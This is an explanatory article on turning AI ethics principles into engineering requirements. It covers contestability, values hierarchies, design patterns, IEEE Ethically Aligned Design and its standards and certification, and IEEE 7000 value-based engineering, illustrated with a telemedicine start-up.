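# Translating AI ethics principles into engineering practice: frameworks and design patterns

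## Principles, requirements and design patterns

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of what an AI system should respect or achieve, such as fairness or privacy. Governments, professional bodies and companies have written many of them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 published sets and noted that many had settled on much the same few ideas.

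Engineers work from requirements. A requirement states what a system must do or be, specifically enough for somebody to check, as in "the page loads within two seconds" rather than "the page is pleasant to use". Researchers and standards bodies have tried to get from principles to requirements in two main ways. Some write principle-based frameworks, which derive guidance from principles or values, as the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, did in *Ethically Aligned Design*. Others collect design patterns, which are named, reusable solutions to recurring problems. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has a catalogue of them for responsible AI, the usual industry name for work meant to make AI systems meet ethics principles.

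### What one principle leaves open

One example is contestability, the principle that people can challenge a decision made with AI. Australia included it in a draft ethics framework in 2019. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, knew of no earlier framework that treated it as a core principle. Under the draft, there "must" be an "efficient" process for such challenges whenever an algorithm affects a person. The final text, the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), uses "should" and "timely" instead, applies only where the impact is significant, and extends to communities, groups and the environment. In October 2025 the government published six simpler practices that build on these principles, but the 2019 wording is still a fair example of what engineers receive.

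To build a loan-scoring system that satisfies the contestability principle, an engineer needs to know who may challenge a decision. Rejected applicants clearly may, but the principle's wording also covers communities and the environment, so somebody has to decide who may act on the environment's behalf. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) lists human operators and third parties alongside the people whom the decision affects. These groups need different software, such as an override button for a loan officer, an appeal form for an applicant and data access for an outside auditor.

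Under the Australian text, people may challenge the "use or outcomes" of an AI system. An outcome is a particular result, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A challenge to "use" could be about whether the bank should score applicants by machine at all, which an appeal form cannot settle. The government leaves the threshold for a "significant" impact to context.

"Timely" does not specify a number of days. European law is firmer about the right to contest decisions. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain decisions that a machine has made alone. Guidance on the article points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but Lyons and colleagues observe that it does not specify how to carry one out. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) lists other routes, namely complaints procedures, tribunals, courts and an interface inside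 the system, and concludes that having so many choices makes it hard to know where to begin.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a high bar for contestability by requiring that people get enough information to use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) requires that the person can get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, with an explanation and a remedy. A bank that only logs complaints would meet neither standard, even though it could claim to have a process.

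Of the 116 published responses to the Australian government's consultation on its draft, Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 that mentioned contestability or a related term. The respondents, mostly academics and companies, agreed that contestability protects individuals and should work much as it does for human decisions. They did not agree on what it is, and they left policy questions, such as what can be contested, to decision makers.

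An engineer who gets no answers may well build whatever is available, which here is likely to be the wrong tool. Counterfactual explanations, a popular choice, identify a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as an income $5,000 higher for someone refused a loan. This helps the applicant do better next time, which researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) sharply distinguishes recourse, which takes the decision as correct, from contestation, where the person thinks it is wrong. If the bank has the wrong data on file, the applicant needs to discover that, and Huang and Grote find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. A bank could therefore offer these explanations as a "contestability" feature and hardly improve the applicant's ability to contest a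 decision.

Principles need much more detail before engineers can work from them. Under the Australian Government's *Contestability* guidance, public agencies should notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an administrative action with a legal or significant effect on them. That covers full automation, automation of one component, and a system that recommends a decision to an official. The notice should set out the person's review rights, and somebody in the agency must be able to answer questions about the action in court. An engineer can start work from these requirements. For instance, the system will have to record which actions involved a model's recommendation so that the agency knows whom to notify. However, the guidance gives no deadline more specific than "timely".

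Alfrink and colleagues also tried to make the principle more specific, drawing a framework of five system features and six development practices from the literature on contestable AI. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) reports that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked the guidance and examples practitioners (the people who build, test, design or manage such systems) would need to apply it.

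### From value to norm to requirement

In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed a structure for translating values into design requirements, which he called a values hierarchy. Van de Poel (2024) restates its three levels in *Design for values*. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable. Norms come next and state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom.

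His example is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and two norms under it are that hens should have enough living space and that they should have laying nests. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a write-up of a lecture he gave, lists requirements for living space that anyone can check with a tape measure: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

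A designer can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is *for the sake of*. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, list four meanings of the phrase: the lower element may be a means to the higher one, be a goal that contributes to it, enable it without contributing directly, or remove an obstacle to it. In the agency case, the record of which actions used a model enables the notice. The notice removes an obstacle to the challenge, which is that people do not know a machine had a part in the decision.

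Some published AI principles belong below the top level. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) puts one set of them on the middle level, as norms that serve broader values such as autonomy and fairness. Contestability also seems to fit there.

None of the steps down is a deduction. Start with the value itself, which people can understand in more than one way. Van de Poel gives three accounts of privacy from the moral and legal literature and applies each to the same product, a health app:

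| What privacy means | What the designer has to build |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: other people do not know the information | An app that collects as little as it can run on, stores data anonymously where possible and deletes it after a time |
| Control: the person decides who gets what, and why | A screen for making and revising those choices, and a database that keeps track of them |
| Contextual integrity: information goes only where people find it fitting, to a doctor but not to an employer | Controls on each data stream, with the norms for sharing agreed beforehand and built in |

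All three designers could truthfully say they had designed for privacy. In its write-up, the Delft institute objects that the usual three-level diagram of the hierarchy hides this choice, and proposes a fourth level for it.

The norms that follow from a principle also depend on the setting. Aizenberg and van den Hoven work through a case in which they translate privacy into informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. They then translate consent into an explicit opt-in and confidentiality into homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. They write that the same three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting.

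Setting the numbers also takes judgement. A floor area of 450 cm² is about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and somebody had to choose that figure, because neither "animal welfare" nor "enough living space" implies it rather than double it. At the lecture, a listener asked whether a designer who cared about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered morally but said that his approach did not cover it.

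A system can also meet every requirement and still fail to uphold the value behind them. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection and wants it to be free from bias. The designers exclude ethnicity as an input, and postcodes too, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn bias from a skewed training set or from the past judgements of civil servants, and inspecting the network may not reveal it. Any method that ends in a list of requirements has this problem, so Umbrello and van de Poel propose monitoring the system throughout its life and redesigning it when something goes wrong.

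Values also conflict. A lighter car burns less fuel but has less room for airbags, so the designer faces a trade-off, where serving one principle better means serving another worse. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle this, and choosing among them again requires judgement. The designer can put the values on a common scale and optimise, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict.

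The political consequence, according to Mittelstadt, is that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about the norms and requirements derived from it, so each step needs its own justification. Recording these justifications in the hierarchy lets people find the step at which they disagree.

### What a design pattern is

Patterns come from a different tradition, which began in architecture. Christopher Alexander and his colleagues published *A Pattern Language* in 1977, with 253 patterns for towns, buildings and rooms. One recommends putting windows on at least two sides of every room, on the grounds that people prefer rooms with daylight from two sides and leave rooms lit from only one side empty. Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides applied the same form to software in their 1994 book *Design Patterns*, which contains 23 patterns. Their Observer pattern,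 for example, is for programs in which many parts must keep up with changes in one part. Those parts register with the one that changes, which then notifies them of each change.

*Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) defines a pattern as a proven solution to a recurring design problem, documented independently of any one technology. A pattern has at least a name, a problem, a solution and consequences, including both benefits and drawbacks. Fuller templates add the context in which the problem arises and known uses, which are real systems or products that already use the pattern. A pattern catalogue is an organised collection of patterns that share a common template. A pattern is closer to a guideline than to a set of instructions, so two teams can apply the same one and write quite different code.

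Huang and Grote's proposal to let people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to a model shows how the template works. As a pattern, it might be called "limited what-if queries". The context is a consequential decision by an opaque model, and the problem is that a single explanation from the organisation may miss the point the person wants to dispute. The solution is the query allowance. The consequences might include a better chance of spotting an error, but also the cost of running the service and the risk that people use it to game the model. Known uses would be the hardest part to fill in, because the idea is a proposal and the pattern writer would still have to find real systems that do it.

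That last field matters because "proven" is a strong claim. Heiland and colleagues searched academic and practitioner sources and extracted 70 patterns for AI-based systems from 51 sources. Of these patterns, 34 were new and 36 were adapted from older software practice. They found only one or two mentions for 51 of the 70 patterns. Many of these are probably sensible, but one or two mentions is weak evidence that a solution is established. The largest groups in the collection concern architecture and deployment, so an engineer who wants a pattern for contestability would have to look elsewhere or adapt an existing one.

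### Whether principles are enough

Mittelstadt argues against relying on principles by comparing AI development with medicine, where a principled approach to ethics has a long record. Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to act in their patients' interest. AI developers in private companies have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies owe their duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a professional history in which its codes changed after particular disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many backgrounds and share no such history.

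Medicine also has methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics review committees, licensing boards and a stock of precedents. Mittelstadt grants that designers have methods for bringing values into technology, but finds that these had mostly been used and studied in universities. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas an engineer expelled from the IEEE can keep working. Mittelstadt acknowledges that principles have not been a complete success in medicine either. His point about law is somewhat dated, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the other three do not depend on the state of the law in 2019.

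Cansu Canca of the AI Ethics Lab replies to this criticism in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, that principles are meant to help developers notice ethical problems and think them through, not to be a complete system for deciding. Canca separates core principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, justice) from instrumental ones such as transparency, which matter only because they protect the core. Developers may substitute one instrumental principle for another. A judge who sets bail with the help of a risk score needs an explanation of the score, but the driver of a car whose software optimises energy use does not need one and is better served by good testing. Canca wants an ethicist involved when core principles conflict, as in a diagnostic system for a contagious disease, where waiting for proper consent leads to deaths and skipping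 it overrides people's autonomy.

Canca and Mittelstadt agree that principles do not settle hard cases, but they disagree about who will. Canca's checklist, called The Box, is for developers whose employer will call an expert when the checklist reveals a real conflict. Mittelstadt expects that a company under commercial pressure often won't, because ethicists and consultations cost money. Canca's article reports no trial of The Box, and studies of practitioners are better evidence of whether companies will call an expert. Canca's reply seems right about what principles are for, but it does not rebut Mittelstadt's points about incentives and accountability.

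*From What to How* (Morley and colleagues, first published in 2019), an early review of methods that Mittelstadt cited, gathered more than 100 tools, methods and pieces of research. It sorted them on a grid, with five ethics principles along one side and the stages of building an AI system, from business case to monitoring, along the other. The entries clustered around explicability, fairness, privacy and accountability, where a software remedy seems possible, and many came with little guidance on how to use them. The inventory is now dated, and some of its links stopped working within a few years, but the difficulty of applying such tools remains. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) still describes toolkits as either too general to be useful or too rigid to adapt to a particular setting.

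Both faults are roughly what one would expect from the two traditions. A framework can set a goal for an engineer without specifying what to build. A pattern describes something to build, but using it presupposes that someone has already picked the right problem, and it includes no argument that solving that problem will satisfy the principle. Can frameworks and patterns fill each other's gaps?

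## IEEE Ethically Aligned Design: guidance derived from eight principles

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a 291-page set of principles and recommendations for autonomous and intelligent systems, its term for AI systems and robots that act with some independence. It is a good test of how much a principle-based framework can help an engineer, because it aims to turn principles into practice and a large group of people developed it over three years.

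### How the IEEE wrote it

The IEEE Global Initiative, a volunteer programme within the organisation's standards arm, published a first draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), in December 2016 and invited comments. Just over a hundred experts wrote it. The draft had four principles, each framed as a question, such as how to make sure that AI systems are accountable. It called its advice "candidate recommendations" because the options were still being weighed. Readers sent back more than 200 pages of comments. More than 250 people worked on the second draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), which added five sections and drew another 300 pages of comments. The first edition, published in 2019, had eight principles and no longer used the word "candidate". Planned chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of very advanced AI were not ready for it.

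By the IEEE's count, more than a thousand people from six continents contributed to Ethically Aligned Design, so its principles have a better claim to represent the profession than a single company's list. But the contributors were volunteers, not a representative sample of any group. The document officially expresses their views and not the IEEE's, although the board of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed it as guidance.

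### Pillars, principles and chapters

At the top are three "pillars". Universal human values covers human rights, well-being and the environment. Political self-determination and data agency is about democracy and people's control over data about themselves. Technical dependability means that systems reliably do what their designers intended, and that somebody checks. Under the pillars come the eight general principles:

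| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Human rights | Systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights |
| 2. Well-being | Creators treat greater human well-being as a primary measure of success |
| 3. Data agency | People can access their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity |
| 4. Effectiveness | Creators and operators provide evidence that the system works and suits its purpose |
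| 5. Transparency | It is always possible to discover the basis of a particular decision |
| 6. Accountability | Systems provide an unambiguous rationale for their decisions |
| 7. Awareness of misuse | Creators guard against all potential misuses and risks |
| 8. Competence | Creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation takes, and operators have it |

Ethically Aligned Design has no separate principle for fairness, which it covers through the anti-discrimination treaties listed under human rights. Seven of the eight principles use "shall", which marks a mandatory requirement in an IEEE standard, but the document is not a standard and compliance is voluntary.

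Ethically Aligned Design has eleven chapters. The first maps the other ten. One of those sets out the principles, and the rest cover subjects such as law, personal data, sustainable development and affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion). A grid shows which chapters relate to each principle. Accountability falls under all three pillars and comes up in seven of the ten chapters. The chapters consist largely of "issues", each with background, recommendations and further reading. According to the IEEE, the first draft already had more than eighty issues and candidate recommendations.

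In the opening chapter, "From Principles to Practice", the IEEE advises readers to find the principles and chapters that matter for their work, then go through the issues and recommendations with their own product in mind. The IEEE describes this as "a simple form of impact assessment and due diligence process". It provides no worksheet and no threshold for a bad result, and it left adaptation to particular sectors for later. The rest of the chapter is mostly about the standards, courses and policy work that the document had inspired.

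### Accountability, from principle to recommendation

Suppose that team follows the accountability principle, which requires "an unambiguous rationale for decisions made". That sounds like a reason for each refused loan. (The summary says "all decisions made", which is a broader requirement.) However, the background under the principle is about blame. The committee writes that people need clarity about how companies make and deploy these systems, that manufacturers must be accountable for legal purposes, and that it should be possible to divide culpability between creators and operators. These are different tasks, because a bank could give every applicant a clear reason without settling whether the bank or its software supplier is responsible for a wrong one.

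Four recommendations follow. Legislatures and courts should clarify liability, if possible before systems go into use. Designers and developers should stay aware of the different cultural norms among their users. "Multi-stakeholder ecosystems" of insurers, police, engineers, lawyers, users and others should work out norms where none exist yet. Only the last recommendation describes something to build, which is a system of registration and record-keeping that makes it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any given system. Creators and operators should register:

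- the intended use
- the training data and training environment
- sensors and real-world data sources
- algorithms
- process graphs
- model features
- user interfaces
- actuators and outputs
- optimisation goals, loss functions (the measure of error that training reduces) and reward functions

The guidance on the principle ends with that list, which doesn't give an engineer enough detail to know what to build. "Training data" could mean a one-line description, a copy of every record or anything in between. The IEEE does not specify who runs the register, who may read it, when to update an entry or how long to keep it. In the following example of a requirement that somebody could build and test, only the data set comes from the IEEE's list: "Whenever the team retrains the model, the release software writes the model's version, an identifier for the data set and the name of the person who approved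 the release to a log, which the bank keeps for seven years."

The register is supposed to show who is responsible, but none of the nine items on the list is a person or a company (presumably each entry would carry the name of whoever filed it). All nine also describe the system as a whole, so the register would not show why the bank refused a particular applicant, which is what the principle is about.

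The chapter on law goes further, but only for AI in courts, policing and legal practice. According to the chapter, responsibility is hard to pin down because the systems are opaque and because many people contribute to them, including programmers who wrote an open-source component years earlier for another purpose. When someone asks who is accountable, the answer is too often "It's hard to say", which in practice means that no one or everyone is accountable.

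Some of the chapter's advice is close to a requirement. Designers should record where each component came from, distinguishing those built in-house from those acquired elsewhere. They should also specify the roles and potential liabilities of the people who will operate the system. Operators should document that they met their obligations, and buyers and suppliers should write clear lines of responsibility into their contracts. An engineer could start the component record right away, since it is essentially a parts list. But the IEEE gives no format for it, and the loan team would have to find it in a chapter about legal systems and decide to use it.

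This advice would not have resolved the chapter's own example. Eric Loomis, arrested in Wisconsin in 2013 over a drive-by shooting, pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because of a risk score from Compas, a proprietary tool. Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could test the tool's validity without seeing its code and that it improperly took gender into account. The state's supreme court rejected both arguments. It held that access to the inputs, the output and validation studies was enough, and that Loomis had not shown any reliance on gender. Ethically Aligned Design calls this a paradox, since Loomis had no way to examine how the tool used gender. Yet its six recommendations for this issue cover documentation, contracts, incentives and openness to audit, and none of them settles whether a defendant may see the code.

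### What the IEEE asks of companies

The chapter on methods is mostly for managers. It begins with the observation that corporations exist to make a profit and that engineers with deadlines may leave social questions to others, such as the legal department. The IEEE asks companies to make senior staff responsible for ethical design, perhaps under a Chief Values Officer, but not to leave ethics to that one person. It also asks them to set up ethics review boards, reward employees who raise concerns, and consult the people who will work alongside a system, such as the occupational therapist who already knows the patient a robot will assist.

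The most usable advice is about timing, because a project manager can put it in a schedule. Companies should set points for formal review, and the moves from discovery to prototype and from prototype to release are natural ones. They should also agree beforehand on "red flags", such as a data set that involves minors, after which the team may have to justify the work further or change it.

Some recommendations in Ethically Aligned Design need as much interpretation as its principles. It says engineers should document a product's data flows, performance, limitations and risks, and suggests judging that documentation by its auditability, accessibility, meaningfulness and readability. It also says companies should carry out "ethical due diligence" before deployment, ideally to standards defined by an international body, or otherwise to standards they write themselves. In the second case, companies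 looking for guidance would have to write their own, and if Mittelstadt is right about commercial pressure, many will set standards that are easy to meet.

### Wide coverage, few decisions

Writing at this level has advantages. The principles apply equally to care robots, driverless cars, diagnostic software and chatbots, and they have stayed relevant longer than most inventories of tools because they do not depend on any particular technique. A team that works through the chapters will find questions it might never have raised, such as whether its training data leave out people without internet access. Policymakers have used the document too. The IEEE reports that the European Commission's expert group on AI named it as a major source for its draft ethics guidelines.

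Ethically Aligned Design ranks benefits to humanity and the environment above commercial considerations, but it does not rank its eight principles against each other. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, who then asks it to delete the data behind the decision. Data agency seems to favour deleting the data, while accountability favours keeping it in case of a later dispute. The bank needs its own rule for such cases.

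A company also cannot show that it complies with the principles. The effectiveness principle comes closest to having a test. Creators should define metrics, report sampling error and design their systems so that they can combine results across deployments, such as a fleet of driverless cars, but they choose the metrics and the pass mark themselves. Nobody could demonstrate that they had guarded against "all potential misuses", as another principle requires. Ethically Aligned Design recognized this problem for transparency and recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels", which led to the transparency standard IEEE 7001.

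Many recommendations also omit who should carry them out. For example, "Systems for registration and record-keeping should be established" does not identify who should establish them. A government, an industry association and a bank would each build a different register, and each could reasonably wait for one of the others to begin. This is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, since often the recommendation would only need to name who should act.

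### The 7000 series of standards

The IEEE's main answer to these gaps was to write standards. When the first edition came out it had fourteen projects under way, numbered P7000 to P7013, where the P marks a project that is not yet a standard. It has since published nine of them, going by a list of AI standards from the IEEE and a newer one, IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, which was current in July 2026:

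| Standard and year | Subject |
|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | A process for considering ethical values during design |
| 7001-2021 | Testable levels of transparency |
| 7002-2022 | A process for protecting privacy in systems that use personal data |
| 7003-2024 | Processes for dealing with bias in algorithms |
| 7005-2021 | How employers collect, use, share and destroy data on employees |
| 7007-2021 | Formal definitions of concepts for ethically driven robots |
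| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems |
| 7010-2020 | Assessing a system's effects on human well-being |
| 7012-2025 | Personal privacy terms that machines can read |

Three more, on children's data, nudging and rating news sources, were still projects when last listed. The remaining two, on personal AI agents and facial analysis, appear on neither list.

Several of these standards each correspond to one of the eight principles, such as 7001 to transparency and 7010 to well-being. Accountability has no standard of its own. The closest is P7999, a newer project on building organisations' ethics oversight into AI projects, with companion parts on qualifying individuals and certifying organisations. If the IEEE completes it, outsiders might be able to check whether an organisation has followed the methods chapter's call for review boards.

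These standards are slow to develop. The bias standard came out in January 2025 after seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the research institute whose staff chaired the working group. P7022, a standard for generative and agentic AI in businesses, was still in draft in July 2026, though the IEEE had by then published two standards on systems that imitate empathy, one of them for general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner. Cost is less of an obstacle since the IEEE (2023) made selected AI ethics standards free to read. Even a published standard may not cover the design itself. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) edition of the process standard, for example, gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy.

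### Certification

*Ethically Aligned Design* also called for an independent international body to check whether products meet ethical criteria. So far, the IEEE runs its own programme instead, now called CertifAIEd, which certifies both people and products. According to the IEEE, a person must have a year's experience of using AI at work, take training that costs about €1,086 and pass an exam to earn a certificate that lasts three years.

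For a product, the company first compares its system with the criteria, and then IEEE-authorised assessors evaluate it. According to the IEEE, assessors' training covers three main pieces of work: a concept of operations, which describes what the system does and how people will use it; an exercise to draw out the ethical values at stake; and a written "Case for Ethics". This goes much further than the 2019 document because it makes someone responsible for judging a particular system.

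The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, so they are narrower than the eight principles. They also resolve the ambiguity about accountability by treating it as responsibility, so the bank could not blame its model. According to the summary in ADMIN's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* (2026), people and organisations design the processes that give a system its autonomy and capacity to learn, and they remain responsible for the outcomes.

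The effect of certification is hard to judge. The IEEE advertises greater trust and lower legal risk and quotes a satisfied official from the City of Vienna, but it doesn't say how many products are certified or compare them with uncertified ones. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association reported that 167 people in 28 countries held a credential from the programme, which is a small number for a worldwide scheme. It was then announcing a joint specification for a possible "AI Trust" label, which grades a system on six principles, not including accountability, instead of passing or failing it. Grades would let a buyer see, for example, that a system is strong on privacy but weak on transparency, which a single mark would hide.

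## IEEE 7000: from stakeholders' values to requirements

IEEE 7000 is a 2021 standard for bringing ethical values into a system during its design. It describes a process by which an organisation finds out which values matter for a particular product and turns them into ethical value requirements. These are requirements on the organisation or the system, each derived from a value that stakeholders hold. The standard has no list of values of its own, unlike Ethically Aligned Design, which gives every team the same eight principles.

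More than 150 experts contributed to the standard over five years, and they decided it should cover all kinds of systems, not mainly AI. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, wrote the first draft and served as vice-chair. The method around the standard is called value-based engineering, and her institute has produced most of the evidence about it.

### What a list of values misses

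*From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) argues that teams who start from a ready-made list of values overlook what matters in their own product. One example compares how two voice assistants replied in 2017 when a user said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa in the United States wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The first reply conveys compassion and the second toughness, and the choice could affect children who grow up with the device. Neither value is among the five most common on published lists, which are transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. A team could perhaps classify the Yandex reply under avoiding harm, but nothing on the list would prompt the team to examine that reply.

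Her other example comes from a student exercise about a system that tracks the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy and named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group had no list and talked to customers in the shop. It concluded that the most important value was help, such as finding a sales assistant quickly, and that customers cared less about privacy once they received help in return for their location.

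The second group worked without a list and also met the customers, so the visit alone may explain the result. Spiekermann also gives no group sizes. Still, identifying help as a value was useful because it suggests a feature (a big green button that summons staff) that designers would not derive from privacy.

Spiekermann draws on Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, to answer sceptics who might call that customer service rather than ethics. Scheler held that values are real qualities that people perceive through feeling, and that anything can carry them, which would include an app. On this view, ethical design means promoting what is good as well as preventing harm. An engineer who finds Scheler's theory implausible can still accept that customers know things about the shop that no general list contains.

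Open elicitation can also miss issues, such as privacy in the shop. Customers who are happy to be tracked still have data protection rights, and they may not know what else the shop could do with data about their movements. Stakeholders also tend to describe a value incompletely. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) accept in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that people's feelings about a value are not enough to define it fully, and that anyone familiar with European data protection law will know aspects of privacy that stakeholders leave out, such as the right to move one's data to another provider.

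Under IEEE 7000, the team therefore consults laws and guidelines later, when it completes its definition of each value and again when it ranks the values. In the shop, the second check should move privacy back above help, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law. So Spiekermann disagrees with the list-makers mainly about when to consult the list. Her advice to talk to people first and consult the list afterwards seems sound, as long as the team does both.

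### From a first description to ranked values

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes the best-documented case, a test of the method on a telemedicine start-up in Vienna. Patients would talk by video to one of the start-up's general practitioners, who would make a first diagnosis and refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly. A team building an AI product would go through the same steps, although this service was not one.

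The team begins with the concept of operations, an outline of what the system does, who uses it, and how data flows through it. The outline should include other companies' systems. The start-up planned to rent video software and cloud storage, and if the cloud provider leaked health records, patients would blame the start-up. Spiekermann and Winkler advise analysing at least the direct suppliers and checking that the company has enough access to influence them. That is difficult for a small company buying a standard cloud service, so the start-up needed to look for an unusually open provider.

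The team then lists the stakeholders, including people who never use the system. The start-up's list had twenty entries, such as students who might want a sick note on exam day, old people without internet access, uninsured migrants who did not speak the national language, and young doctors with too little reputation to earn a good rating. The team also writes down what each group expects to happen to its data, which can expose a conflict before anyone has discussed values. For instance, specialists would probably expect their colleagues' ratings of them to stay confidential, while the company might want to make money from those ratings.

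Stakeholder representatives then answer three questions, each from a different ethical theory:

- **Utilitarianism**, which judges actions by their consequences: what good and bad effects would the system have if people used it on a large scale?
- **Virtue ethics**, which is about character: what would the system do to the character of the people it affects in the long run?
- **Duty ethics**, which is about principles that everyone should follow: which of our own principles does the system affect that we would want society to preserve?

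All three theories are Western, so the standard encourages a fourth question from the local ethical or spiritual tradition where there is one.

The start-up's business plan listed twelve values, such as efficiency and convenience. Using the three questions, participants identified 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. The utilitarian question yielded the most ideas and the virtue question the most original ones. Participants saw that doctors who rate each other might become competitive, greedy and dishonest, and that patients might lie on a video call to get a quick sick note.

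The method depends on talking to the people affected, so it matters who these participants were. The 2020 paper refers to stakeholder representatives. Spiekermann, writing about the same start-up a year later, credits innovation management students with identifying 54 distinct harms and 63 distinct benefits. If the students were standing in for the other groups, they could only imagine what an uninsured migrant, for example, fears about a video consultation.

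A specialist, called the value lead in the standard, sorts the answers into core values and value qualities. A core value is central to the system and wanted for its own sake. A value quality is a particular way in which the system can fulfil a core value or fail to. When participants mentioned data security, anonymity and control over health records, the value lead treated all three as qualities of privacy. Reducing 467 ideas to 14 core values took several days. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that counting how often each value comes up can miss an essential one that is rarely mentioned. They tell the value lead to rely on judgement and then confirm the result with the participants.

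The organisation's leaders and stakeholder representatives now rank the core values by seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking by their own principles.
4. It respects any ethical principles it has already published.
5. It can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
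6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

If the harms outweigh the benefits at this point, the organisation should drop the product.

Spiekermann and Winkler follow Scheler in believing that values have a natural order, so they say the ranking does not treat values as trade-offs. Respect, for example, is higher than efficiency, because people can always ask what efficiency is good for. The telemedicine case makes this hard to accept, because the choice there looks very much like a trade-off. The researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a platform where doctors helped each other with difficult diagnoses. Doctors would have had to share patients' records, so the platform would have needed strong privacy protection. The chief executive instead put equality first, which led to a service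 that quickly passes any patient to the right specialist and stores as little data as possible. A company could apparently defend either ranking under all seven criteria. The criteria rule out some bad rankings, but the people doing the ranking still have to choose between reasonable ones.

### Following equality to a system requirement

For the chief executive, equality meant that every patient should be able to reach a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance. The team identified four qualities of this value:

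- The service includes poor and uninsured people.
- It does not exclude people who have no computer or are nervous about using one.
- The specialists it recommends are willing to treat the patients it sends.
- Its own doctors do not give a patient less care because of biasing information on the screen.

For each quality, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements. The standard allows these to be technical or organisational, and Spiekermann and Winkler recommend giving each a minimum threshold that somebody can check later. Some of their own examples are less exact. One requires that users be able to give consent in an easy and informed way, with information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". To test that, a team would still have to decide how many laypeople must understand the text, and how well.

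Risk-based design leads from these requirements to the system. For each requirement, the team identifies threats, meaning anything that could stop the requirement from being met, and chooses controls to deal with them. Management handles some requirements directly, with no change to the software. Most of the others go through a fairly light analysis of threats and controls. A fuller analysis is used for values where failure could seriously harm people or break the law, such as the privacy of health records. The team first assesses how much damage a failure would do to each group and how likely each threat is, then picks controls of matching strength and records the risk that remains. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that nobody can calculate the probability of many social threats, so the team only has to judge whether a threat is realistic.

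Everything goes into the value register, a numbered record that links each core value to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. In the sample entry below, the core value, quality and control come from the telemedicine case, and the other rows illustrate how a team might complete the entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Core value | Equality |
| 1.4 Value quality | Patients do not lose care because of biasing information |
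| 1.4.1 Ethical value requirement | Uninsured patients get consultations as thorough as insured patients do |
| Threat | A doctor sees that a patient is uninsured and hurries the call |
| Control (system requirement) | The doctor's screen does not display insurance status |
| Threshold | Average call length differs by less than 5% between the two groups |
| Sign-off | Chief executive for the ranking, lead engineer for the remaining risk |

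The control is easy to build, and a tester can check it in minutes. It may not be enough, since a patient can mention being uninsured during the call. It also complicates the software, which must use insurance status to refer uninsured patients to specialists who will take them, while keeping that status off the doctor's screen. The threshold is valuable because it lets the company detect unequal calls even when the screen is correct.

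The register would also show that few of the requirements for equality concern software. Spiekermann and Winkler give five sample requirements for the qualities of equality, and all five are organisational. Above all, the start-up had to find specialists who would treat poor patients at a price they could afford, because without them a database meant to provide equality would be useless.

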